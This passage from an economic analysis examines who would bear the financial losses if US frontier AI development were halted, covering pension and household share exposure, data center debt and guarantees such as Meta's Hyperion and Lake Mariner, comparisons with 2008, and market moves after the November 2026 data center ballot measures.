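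A halt could also reduce the hyperscalers' enormous AI costs. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle could own close to $2 trillion of property and equipment by 2030. Spread over five years, that cost would reduce their profits by about $400 billion a year, roughly as much as all five earned in 2025. A halt that stopped new purchases would spare them some of this, but not the cost of equipment they already own, and they would lose the revenue they hoped to earn from the equipment they didn't buy. Their shares should still be less vulnerable than Nvidia's, because their savings would come out of the revenue of Nvidia and other suppliers.

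### How unusual is this concentration?

Bianco adapted a Bank of America chart to compare his 49 percent with earlier booms. That share is higher than every earlier peak on the chart except the railroad boom of the nineteenth century. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how extreme the present is, though, because he used his broader list only for the current figure and kept the bank's own definitions for earlier booms. If he had also added the electricity companies and equipment makers that benefited from the internet, the peak in 2000 would have been higher too.

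The railroad comparison is also less alarming than it sounds. For most of the nineteenth century, few manufacturers sold shares to the public, so railroads were bound to make up a large part of the stock market. Investors today can choose from hundreds of other large companies, and the AI companies' share of the market is high because investors value them highly.

High share prices are a better reason to worry. In EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens found that investors across the whole market were paying about $40 for each dollar of companies' annual profit. This price-earnings ratio was higher than in 1929 and had been higher only around 2000. He also found that technology shares had outperformed other shares by less than they did in the internet boom. Investors were therefore paying a lot for shares in general, so disappointment about AI could lower the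 share prices of companies that have little to do with it.

### Who owns the shares?

In a 2025 Gallup survey cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, about 62 percent of Americans said they owned stocks. Someone with $2,000 in a 401(k) counts as much as a billionaire in that figure, but the richest tenth of households own the great majority of shares by value.

The richest people are even more exposed. The technology billionaires in Bloomberg's index of the world's richest people, about a fifth of those listed, were worth $4.8 trillion in October 2026, according to 凤凰网. That is about eight times the $610 billion in technology shares that Bloomberg found in more than 70 pension funds.

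That $610 billion was about 44 percent of those funds' share investments, while other estimates of pension funds' exposure to AI are around 10 percent. The Equable Institute, a pension research group, estimated that state and local funds had $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies in June 2026, or 9 to 11 percent of their assets (John 2026, *'There is no escaping'*). The dollar amounts are similar, but the percentages differ, mainly because Equable divided by all of the funds' assets, including bonds and property, while Bloomberg divided only by their shares. The lower percentage is the better guide to how much a fund could lose.

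Some pension funds are much more exposed than average. AI companies make up 18.7 percent of the assets of Colorado's public pension system and 10.4 percent at CalPERS, the California public employees' fund and the largest of its kind, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. The article attributes much of this to funds that track market indexes. Equable likewise concluded that little of the exposure came from explicit decisions to bet on AI. 赵 reports a separate analysis of about 50 large pension funds, which found that their AI exposure was, on average, barely higher than their benchmarks would imply.

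Nvidia alone is a fairly small risk to these funds. CalPERS reported about 46 million Nvidia shares in June, which would have been worth about $11 billion at the October record and $5.8 billion at the low on November 20. That loss of around $5 billion is less than 1 percent of CalPERS's assets, which exceed $600 billion. If every company on Equable's list lost half its value, state and local funds as a whole would lose about 5 percent.

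A public pension promises a fixed benefit, so when the market falls, the fund's shortfall grows but a retired teacher's monthly check does not shrink. Equable's director, Anthony Randazzo, told John that retirement systems reassess their costs each year, and state agencies, cities and schools may then have to pay more into them. To do so, they have to raise taxes or cut services, and in the long run workers may get less generous benefits. The cost of a halt would therefore show up in local budgets over several years.

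People with 401(k)s bear the loss themselves when share prices fall. Recent retirees are in the worst position because they may have to sell shares at low prices to cover living expenses, and then miss any later recovery on those shares. A 30-year-old has decades to wait for prices to recover and buys new shares at lower prices in the meantime.

Foreigners also own a good deal of the US market, and some large investors have become wary. Pension funds in Australia, Canada and Britain now hold less in US shares than a global index would imply, according to 金融界's *全球超级养老金集体减配美股，AI集中度敲响警钟！* (2026), which reports on a Financial Times survey. Several funds said they didn't want so much of their money to depend on the same few companies, though they had not turned against AI.

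### What the 2026 listings changed

Until recently, ordinary savers could invest in the leading AI developers mostly through larger companies or through pension funds that bought private stakes. That began to change in 2026, when SpaceX, a rocket company with an AI business, listed its shares. The listing raised a record $86.2 billion at a valuation of $1.8 trillion, so only about 5 percent of the company passed to new owners.

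SpaceX is already among the 15 companies that make up most of public pension funds' AI holdings. It is not yet in the S&P 500, because a company's shares must trade for 12 months before the index can include it. Savers whose only shares are in an S&P 500 fund therefore own no SpaceX shares.

Anthropic had filed to list by early November but was not yet trading. Investors told its banks that it might be worth $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had filed confidentially and hoped to list as early as 2027. The S&P 500 was worth roughly $65 trillion, based on Nvidia's market value and its weight in the index. SpaceX and Anthropic together would make up about 5 percent of the index if it eventually included both at full value. Their weights would be smaller at first because the index counts only shares that the public can trade.

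A saver with 2 percent of their portfolio in Anthropic would be far more exposed to a halt than one with 2 percent in Amazon, which would still have its retail business. Stock market listings of companies like Anthropic could therefore increase the public's dependence on frontier AI by more than one would expect from their portfolio weights. The listings would also give more voters a reason to oppose a halt, although most savers would have only small amounts at stake.

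New listings could weaken the market even without a halt, because many investors would sell other AI shares to buy the new ones. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, Inker and Pease (2026) ask whether a growing supply of shares could end the boom while demand for AI stays strong.

### From share prices to spending

The wealth effect is the main way a fall in share prices could reduce US output without any change in construction. For example, a couple in their late fifties who lose $100,000 from their 401(k)s still have their salaries, but they need to rebuild their savings, so they put off a new kitchen and take a cheaper holiday. Builders and hotels then earn less and cut workers' hours, and some of those workers spend less too. Most people adjust their spending gradually, so a fall that reverses within a few weeks has little effect.

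The effect of share prices on spending is hard to measure because both often respond to the same news. If investors expect a recession, shares may fall just before households cut back, even if the fall in shares didn't cause the cuts. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing local areas in the United States. When the national market rises, areas where residents own more shares gain more wealth, so the paper tests whether employment and pay also rise more in those areas.

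Jobs and pay grew in industries that sell to local people, such as restaurants, but not in industries whose products sell across the country, which fits the idea that local spending drove the growth. From this the researchers estimated that households spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. An earlier version of the study gave 2.8 cents, according to NBER's *New Estimates of the Stock Market Wealth Effect*. Bivens uses 2 cents. These figures are averages per dollar of wealth, so they already account for rich people owning most of the shares and spending little of any gain.

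Multiplying households' stock market losses by one of these figures gives the fall in their spending. If households lose $3 trillion and spend 3 cents less for each dollar lost, spending falls by $90 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of a GDP of roughly $34 trillion.

| Fall in household share wealth | Lost spending at 2 cents per dollar | Lost spending at 3 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | $60 billion (0.2% of GDP) | $90 billion (0.3%) |
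| $10 trillion | $200 billion (0.6%) | $300 billion (0.9%) |
| $20 trillion | $400 billion (1.2%) | $600 billion (1.8%) |

The table covers only the first round of lost spending by US households. It leaves out further cuts by people whose income depends on that spending, such as builders and hotel workers, and any response by the Federal Reserve, which could lower interest rates to encourage other spending. Foreign investors' losses mostly reduce spending abroad, so the total value lost on the US market overstates the damage to US demand.

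Bivens treats the wealth effect as one of two channels through which AI supports the economy, with capital spending as the other. Spending on data center and power construction, equipment, software and research added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. He attributes at most the difference, about 0.35 points, to AI, before subtracting imports. He considers the wealth effect larger and more fragile, because investors can change their minds about a company's future profits in a day. Adding the two channels and rounding up aggressively, he gets close to 1 percent of GDP, which he thinks might be enough to cause a recession if both disappeared quickly.

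Furman's simulation supports the same ranking. In it, the AI buildout alone raises GDP by 0.3 percent, and adding the rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6 percent. The two together lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

### A crash on the scale of 2000

The most widely quoted estimate of what households could lose comes from Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. In a 2025 essay for The Economist, she calculated that a stock market fall as severe as the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70 percent of US GDP in 2024, and foreign investors $15 trillion.

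The estimate assumes that share prices fall by the same percentage as they did after 2000. Households would lose several times as much as they did then, because Americans greatly increased their shareholdings in the decade and a half before the estimate. She was not predicting such a crash, and her calculation isn't specific to a halt.

Households had about $51 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025. Econbrowser's *What If?* uses 26 percent for the drop in share prices after 2000, and a fall of that size would cost households about $13 trillion. A loss of $20 trillion would require a fall of 39 percent. Either fall could reasonably be described as "the same as 2000", because the S&P 500 fell by about half from its peak to its lowest point but by less over shorter periods.

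In May 2026 Gopinath estimated that a comparable shock would take about 2.5 percentage points off US GDP and cause a recession through lost wealth alone, according to Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026). This is more than the table shows for a $20 trillion loss, even at 3 cents per dollar. For lost spending alone to reduce GDP that much, households would have to cut back by a little over 4 cents for each dollar they lost. The required cutback would be smaller if the loss were larger or if the first cuts in spending led to many further cuts. Some older estimates of the wealth effect ranged from 3 to 5 cents, but they were based on the assumption that households take several years to adjust fully, which would spread out the damage and give the Federal Reserve more time to respond.

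## Who has lent the money, and who loses if spending stops?

When AI shares fall, shareholders lose money, and the loss spreads mainly because they then spend less. Nobody defaults, because Nvidia never promised its shareholders a particular price. Lenders, however, have been promised repayment, and they usually owe the money to others, such as a bank's depositors or an insurer's policyholders. If a borrower stops paying, the lender may have to raise cash by selling whatever it can sell quickly, including assets unrelated to AI. Those sales lower prices for other owners of the same assets, and some of them may then have to sell too.

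How soon a loss reaches the lender depends on how much of the money the owner borrowed. Suppose a developer builds a data center for $100 million, $80 million of it borrowed. If the building loses 15 percent of its value, the developer loses $15 million and the lender can still recover everything. If it loses 40 percent, the developer loses its entire $20 million and the lender loses another $20 million.

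Investors who bought shares with borrowed money can also be forced to sell. This happened on a small scale in the autumn of 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that, according to the Bank of England, hedge funds amplified the swings in AI shares by cutting their borrowing, though the effect on other markets was limited.

### Profits, then bonds

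The safest funding for the buildout is the hyperscalers' own profit, because if a company pays for a data center out of its advertising revenue and the building turns out to be useless, the loss falls on its shareholders rather than on lenders. But spending has grown quickly. In March 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion on capital expenditure that year, according to *After the AI Crash*. By November, Bloomberg expected six hyperscalers to spend more than $850 billion on AI projects in 2026, up 83 percent from 2025, according to 凤凰网.

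Profits no longer cover all of this spending. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, shows that capex is taking up a growing share of the five largest hyperscalers' operating cash flow. The paper cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers will need for computing between 2025 and 2028. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) expected outside investors to provide about half of a possible $5 trillion over five years, mostly as debt.

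A bond is a loan that investors can resell to each other. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and cautious investors such as insurers buy large amounts of those in the upper grades, called investment-grade bonds. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate issuance. This borrowing would equal more than a third of their expected capex. If chipmakers and data center operators are included, the AI industry is borrowing more than the British government.

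These bonds are fairly safe for lenders even in a halt, because most hyperscalers have large businesses that don't depend on frontier AI. Alphabet had $49 billion of long-term debt in 2025, more than three times its usual level, but that is small compared with its profits. Oracle, however, owes more than any of the other four, and by March its credit rating was just above junk.

Developers such as TeraWulf and Applied Digital build data centers and lease them to AI companies. By October 13, 2026, such developers had sold more than $43 billion of junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade, compared with $8.5 billion in all of 2025 and none before that. Technology companies now account for a record 19.7 percent of junk bond issuance. A halt would threaten these bonds far more than Alphabet's, because a developer with only data centers and a few tenants has little other income.

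Some developers have also asked lenders to count value that does not exist yet. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) describes one that requested a loan of 150 percent, apparently of the project's cost, arguing that the facility would be worth more once the tenant started paying rent. If the rent never started, a lender that had agreed could not recover the full loan even by selling the building for its full cost.

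### Debt in a separate company

A hyperscaler can also use a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for a single project, to own the data center and owe the debt. The hyperscaler rents the data center from the SPV, which uses the rent to repay its lenders.

The largest example is Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana that will cost about $30 billion and use around 2 gigawatts of power. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The resulting joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt therefore pays for about 90 percent of the campus. At the end of 2025, Meta's own debt ratio was 25 percent using the book value of its equity and 4 percent using the market value.

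Lenders accepted so much debt because Meta had promised to protect them. Meta has committed to five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, but at each renewal it can give up part of the campus. The owner then puts that part up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, rated the debt only one notch below Meta's own. In a halt, many other owners would also be selling data centers, so Meta would probably owe a large part of the guarantee. It could pay this out of its advertising business, and its shareholders would then bear the loss.

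Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta will cover the difference through its rent, at a cost of more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, the debt, the future leases and the guarantee all stay off Meta's balance sheet for now, although Meta is certain to owe either the rent or whatever the guarantee requires. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value a company more highly when it looks like a software business than when it looks like a utility.

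Arrangements of this kind are now common. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was off their balance sheets. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The total also includes purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that it measures what the companies might have to pay, so it is not an estimate of losses. If Amazon cancels an order for servers, the supplier loses a sale, but no lender loses money unless the supplier had borrowed against that sale.

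### Private credit and loans secured on chips

Much of the money for SPVs and developers comes from private credit, loans made by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. Morgan Stanley projected that private credit would supply about $800 billion of the roughly $1.15 trillion in debt the buildout would need between 2025 and 2028, and that corporate bonds would supply only $200 billion. Hyperscalers will sell more than $200 billion of bonds in 2026 alone, so the projection was too low for bonds and may be too low for total debt.

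Private credit funds lend mostly savers' money, which comes from pension plans, insurance companies and, increasingly, individuals. Investors in some of these funds have already been asking for their money back, for reasons that go well beyond AI. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reports that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR have all limited withdrawals.

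Such limits help prevent a run. A bank has to repay its depositors on demand, but a private credit fund can make investors wait, so it does not have to sell its loans for whatever it can get. Investors who still need cash may sell shares or government bonds instead.

Some private loans are secured on the chips. These loans came to a little over $20 billion in March 2026. In a single later deal, investors led by funds of Apollo, a private investment firm, committed $34.5 billion to buy computing systems for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A company set up for the deal (an SPV) buys racks of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the racks sold.

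Senior lenders in the deal provide $30 billion, mostly at 5.75 percent interest, and are repaid first. Junior lenders provide $4.5 billion and earn 8.5 percent because they take the risk of being repaid last. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when customers install more TPUs, has promised to cover the senior lenders' losses up to a reported $29 billion.

The table shows who would lose if Anthropic stopped paying after the SPV had borrowed the full amount but repaid none of it. The resale values are hypothetical.

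| Resale value of the racks | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 billion | $13 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $7 billion | $23 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the racks became worthless and Broadcom honored its guarantee, the lenders as a group would lose $5.5 billion, or 16 percent of what they had lent. But in a halt, Broadcom would have to pay just as its AI chip orders were collapsing. The guarantee protects lenders very well if Anthropic alone runs into trouble, but less well against a halt, which would hit Anthropic, the resale value of the racks and Broadcom at the same time.

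Chips are generally poor collateral. Lenders have financed aircraft in a similar way for decades, but an airliner keeps earning money for much longer than an AI chip, which soon loses value as newer chips come out. A full shutdown would leave very few buyers for the chips. If the halt covered only frontier training, they would still be useful for inference, and their price might hold up reasonably well.

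### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Equipment makers have long lent money to their customers. During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent their customers more than $10 billion. AI suppliers also buy shares in their customers, on a much larger scale. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, which buys computing from them. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with six financial companies, including BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Apollo.

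The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 of these circular deals made since 2023. In these deals, AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and in exchange committed to $1.4 trillion in future revenue for the other side (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a summary of the IMF's October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*).

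In a smaller example with the same proportions, investors and lenders would give an AI developer about $9.5 billion, and the developer would promise to buy $14 billion of chips and computing. If a halt made the developer cancel, the supplier would lose the expected sales, its shares in the developer would fall in value, and the debt in the deal would become riskier. Jason Wu of the IMF called this a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

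The equity in these deals is less of a concern than the $650 billion of debt. If Nvidia's stake in a customer becomes worthless, Nvidia's shareholders lose, and Nvidia has ample profits to absorb the loss. Lenders, however, may have relied on revenue that one AI company had promised to another. If Nvidia had paid its profits out to shareholders instead of investing in its customers, the shareholders might still have put much of the money into AI, as *After the AI Crash* acknowledges, but they would have spread it more widely, and one failure would have been less likely to set off others.

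### How a loss would reach a pension fund

Lake Mariner, a data center site in New York State, is an example of the full chain from lenders to AI company. Project companies owned by its developer, TeraWulf, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent interest, or about $248 million a year. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will lease the buildings for an initial ten years and supply the computing capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return.

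If the government ordered a full shutdown when some of the buildings were finished and others were under construction, Anthropic would lose its revenue and stop paying Fluidstack. Fluidstack would need another customer for 378 megawatts of computing capacity when every other AI landlord was looking for one too, so it would stop paying rent.

The loss on the finished buildings passes next to Google. Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. If its payments cover everything, the loss goes no further than Google's shareholders.

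Lenders are more exposed on the unfinished buildings, because Google's promise takes effect only when each building's lease begins, and TeraWulf has to complete the building first. TeraWulf has committed to fund completion, but if spending stopped, it would be paying to finish buildings that nobody wanted to rent. Its shareholders would lose first, and if it ran out of money, the lenders would have to recover what they could from the site and the half-built structures. A data center moratorium that stopped work already under way would therefore hurt these lenders even if Anthropic were doing well.

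If TeraWulf can't pay, the lenders take over the property. Suppose the property was worth $4 billion before the halt and sells for $2.4 billion afterward. TeraWulf loses its $800 million stake, and the lenders recover $2.4 billion of their $3.2 billion, a loss of 25 percent.

Suppose a life insurer has 1 percent of its assets in loans like this and $10 of its own capital for every $100 of assets. It would lose 0.25 percent of its assets, or 2.5 percent of its capital, which is painful but not dangerous. An insurer with 20 percent of its assets in such loans would lose half its capital and might have to sell other investments. A public pension fund with the same loans would pass its loss on to state and local budgets, as it would with losses on shares.

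Lenders' total losses matter less than how concentrated those losses are, which is hard to find out. Regulators can see that an insurer has invested in a private credit fund, but it is much harder to tell how many of the fund's borrowers depend on the same few AI companies.

A frontier training halt might not start this chain. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May 2026. If the company could keep selling its existing models, it could probably keep paying for much of its capacity. Some landlords would still suffer. Van Nieuwerburgh expects hyperscalers that need less computing to move work out of leased data centers and into their own. Even a modest fall in demand could therefore leave leased buildings empty, and outside lenders have financed many of them.

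### Would a government ban release the tenant?

A tenant that could end its lease because of a halt would shift much of its loss to the landlord and the landlord's lenders.

Meta can first leave Hyperion in 2033, when the first lease, which starts in 2029, comes up for renewal, and leaving triggers the guarantee. The Lake Mariner arrangement applies if the tenant defaults. In their descriptions of these deals, neither Van Nieuwerburgh nor Epoch AI mentions a clause that would release the tenant if the government banned the use of the building. The contracts may still contain one. Commercial leases often have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from obligations that an event outside its control prevents it from meeting. But many of these clauses don't excuse the tenant from paying rent, and equipment leases often require payment whatever happens.

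If the contract doesn't settle the matter, a tenant can ask a court to end the lease on the grounds that the ban has destroyed the lease's purpose. American courts rarely agree. In 1941 a car dealer leased a site in Beverly Hills to sell new cars, and a few months later the federal government halted and then rationed new-car sales because of the war. The dealer moved out, but in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944) the California Supreme Court ruled that the dealer still owed the rent, because the restrictions had not destroyed the whole value of the lease and the landlord had offered to allow other uses. The court also thought the dealer could have foreseen the restrictions when signing.

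That reasoning would hurt AI tenants. After a halt to frontier training, a tenant could still use the building for inference, so its case would be weak. Its case would be stronger after a full shutdown, but it could still use the building for ordinary cloud computing, though probably at a loss. After years of public debate about pausing AI, a company that signed a lease in 2026 would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a halt. Courts in other states might rule differently, and a law that imposed a halt could set rules for existing contracts.

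Lenders could be worse off if the tenant, Fluidstack, won. A guarantor usually owes only what the tenant owes, unless the guarantee says otherwise. If a court decided that Fluidstack no longer owed any rent, Google might argue that it had nothing left to guarantee. If that argument succeeded, the guarantee that persuaded investors to lend would not cover the lost rent.

### Does this look like 2008?

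Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, thinks the end of the AI boom could harm the wider economy. In *After the AI Crash* he distinguishes two ways the boom could end. In a "sectoral bubble burst", like the one in 2000, technology shares fall and many AI suppliers fail, but most of the harm stays within the industry. In an economy-wide crash, lenders lose so much that they also stop lending to businesses unconnected to AI. Some funds and insurers may fail, households and companies spend less out of fear, and more businesses go under. This is roughly what happened in 2008, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs in a crisis that began with mortgages.

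He thinks the second outcome is possible because of the size of the boom and the way companies are paying for it. The argument from size is weaker, since it relies partly on a share-of-growth figure for early 2025 that doesn't subtract imports.

The argument from financing is stronger. Before 2008, many lenders sold their mortgages to investors, so they had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader that the same practice is emerging in data center mortgages. In 2025, lenders packaged more than $20 billion of data center debt into securities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Levy Economics Institute working paper, Wray (2026) also finds that AI's fragile financing resembles the run-up to 2008 much more than the dot-com boom. Wray adds that the dot-com companies left a network that later proved useful, whereas the AI boom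 will leave waste. That is fair for many of the chips but too strong for buildings and power connections, which can last for decades.

The main reply is that banks have much less at stake now than in 2008. Americans then owed more than $10 trillion on home mortgages, or about 70 percent of GDP, and banks held a large part of that debt directly or through securities. The $1.15 trillion of debt that Morgan Stanley projected for the buildout is about 3 percent of today's GDP. Even the Bank of England's $4 trillion figure is about 12 percent, and most of that amount may never cause a loss to any lender.

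The lenders' own funding is also more stable than it was in the 2008 crisis. Many financial companies had then bought mortgage securities with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks, and they collapsed when their lenders refused. Beignet's debt doesn't mature until 2049, and private credit funds can limit withdrawals, so AI lenders could lose a great deal of money without having to raise the cash all at once.

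The IMF's tests broadly support this reply. They suggest the banking system as a whole would still have enough capital after an AI-led market correction and a further rise in bond yields, according to World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the IMF at length. But in the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22 percent of global banking assets would fall below regulatory capital limits, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The scenario includes shocks besides AI, so the result can't measure the effect of a halt, but it shows that a good part of the system is already weak.

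Banks are also connected to AI through the funds they lend to. US bank loans to nonbank lenders and investment funds grew by 18 percent in 2026, and banks' exposure to private equity and private credit grew by 30 percent. The IMF doesn't think these exposures threaten the financial system on their own, but it warns that they could cause significant losses under severe stress. Some private credit funds have promised to lend more whenever their borrowers ask. In a crisis, many borrowers would ask at once, and funds that ran short of cash would have to cut other lending.

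Official warnings became more serious during 2026, though no institution has predicted a crash. In April the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would have a modest effect on financial stability. By October it ranked an AI-driven correction among the three main risks to markets, with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it was making stress more likely to spread. It also found that the UK financial system had been resilient and that recent market turmoil had spread little. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is premature to say that AI infrastructure poses the same kind of systemic risk as past credit booms.

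The evidence so far fits his view better than Ramzanali's. AI debt alone looks too small, and too well backed by rich guarantors, to cause another crisis like 2008. The debt would be more dangerous if a halt came when other parts of the financial system were already in trouble. Data center property, for example, may not cushion other losses as investors hoped. Shares in data center property companies used to fall by about 5 percent when the whole stock market fell by 10 percent, but in recent years they have tended to fall by about 10 percent.

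Government bonds may also offer investors less protection than usual. Investors usually buy them when shares fall, but yields were already near two-decade highs in several advanced economies in late 2026, partly because investors worried about government debt. The Bank of England reported that many hedge funds use borrowed money to hold government bonds. If losses on AI shares forced those funds to sell their bonds, bond prices would fall and borrowing costs would rise further. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that higher yields also reduce the value of bonds used as collateral, so funds that needed cash to cover their AI losses could borrow less against their remaining bonds.

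## What happened to markets when voters backed limits on data centers?

No government has halted frontier AI, so nobody has seen how markets would react. The nearest case began with the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, when voters in dozens of places also voted on whether to allow more data centers. Two days later, the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025.

### What voters decided

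Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* that Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, expected 40 of 41 data center measures to pass. Bloomberg Economics counted 46 local measures that had passed or were on track to pass. At least 17 banned large data centers outright, and 11 Ohio towns passed total or near-total bans. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote.

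A town can only block projects within its own borders, so the races for governor mattered more to investors. The winners in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had campaigned on stopping or pausing construction statewide, and the governors of New York and Oregon had pledged to extend existing moratoriums. The research firm Cleanview found that about 40 percent of pending US data center capacity was in states where new governors had promised restrictions of some kind. Goldman Sachs estimated that local moratoriums might affect about 45 percent of planned capacity, according to 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

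These were still promises. Ohio's new governor, Amy Acton, can stop state permits by executive order once she takes office in January, but she needs the legislature to extend the state's freeze on tax credits for data centers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress but disagree on what to do. Progressives want construction to stop, while moderates want hearings first. Democrats also expect President Trump to veto their AI bills, so Goldman's economists thought federal policy was unlikely to change.

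The election made a patchy moratorium on data centers more likely, mainly from 2028 onward, because much new capacity will open in 2027 anyway. None of the ballot measures banned training more capable models. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is usually optimistic about the industry, estimated that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would not be built and that up to 20 percent would face much longer reviews. He still expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

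### From the October record to the December recovery

The table compares the S&P 500 with its record close on October 6 and with its close on Election Day. Levels marked "about" are calculated from published percentages.

| Date | S&P 500 | Change since Election Day | Below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | about 7,820 | | |
| November 3 (Election Day) | about 7,570 | | 3.2% |
| November 4 | 7,689 | +1.6% | 1.6% |
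| November 5 | 7,354 | −2.8% | 5.9% |
| November 13 | 7,562 | −0.1% | 3.3% |
| November 19 | 7,176 | −5.2% | 8.2% |
| November 20 | 6,910 | −8.7% | 11.6% |
| December 1 (2 p.m.) | about 7,400 | −2.2% | 5.3% |

AI shares were already falling before the vote. On October 22 they pulled the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite down 2.6 percent, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Investors had worried for months that expensive borrowing would slow data center construction and that AI shares cost too much.

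Stocks first rallied after the election. On November 4, the S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3 percent, its best day after a midterm since 1982. Oil fell more than 8 percent. Investors seemed to hope that divided government would bring steadier policy. But the power company Vistra fell 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, fell 13 percent on fears of moratoriums, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Nvidia fell only 3 percent, and some of the biggest technology companies rose.

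Selling spread overnight to Asia, where many of the suppliers are. Seoul's main index fell 5.3 percent on November 5, with trading pauses during the session, while Taipei's fell 3.2 percent and Tokyo's 1.8 percent. The memory chipmaker SK Hynix lost 9.4 percent, and Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, lost 15 percent. Markets with fewer AI companies mostly rose, with Hong Kong up 3.7 percent, India 2.8 percent and Australia 2.6 percent, according to the Associated Press's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). The article quoted a strategist who attributed the gains in Europe and China to hopes that a Democratic Congress would press for lower tariffs.

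Later that day, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent in New York, the Nasdaq Composite 5.5 percent and Nvidia 9.3 percent, according to Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite ended the day in a correction, 11.9 percent below its record. News reports put Thursday's loss in US share value at about $3 trillion, but compared with Election Day, the S&P 500 was down 2.8 percent and the Dow only about half a percent.

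By November 13, the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had been on Election Day, based on the closing level in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). On November 20, it lost 3.7 percent and closed in a correction, while Nvidia lost 13.8 percent, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). Stocks in Seoul and Tokyo each fell about 5 percent that day, and stocks in Taipei fell 5.65 percent.

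The following week was Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). By the afternoon of December 1, the S&P 500 had recovered more than half of its fall from its record high, although Nvidia was still down by about a third. But on December 4, Nvidia was down another 8.1 percent with an hour of trading left, and the S&P 500 had lost its gains for the week.

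The S&P 500 fell about 910 points from its record to its low on November 20. It lost about 250 of those points before the vote and another 210 or so in the two days after. It then regained nearly all of the 210 before losing 650 in a single week. It is hard to attribute the whole correction to the election, because most of the fall came after the index had recovered from its first reaction to the vote.

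### Who lost and who did not

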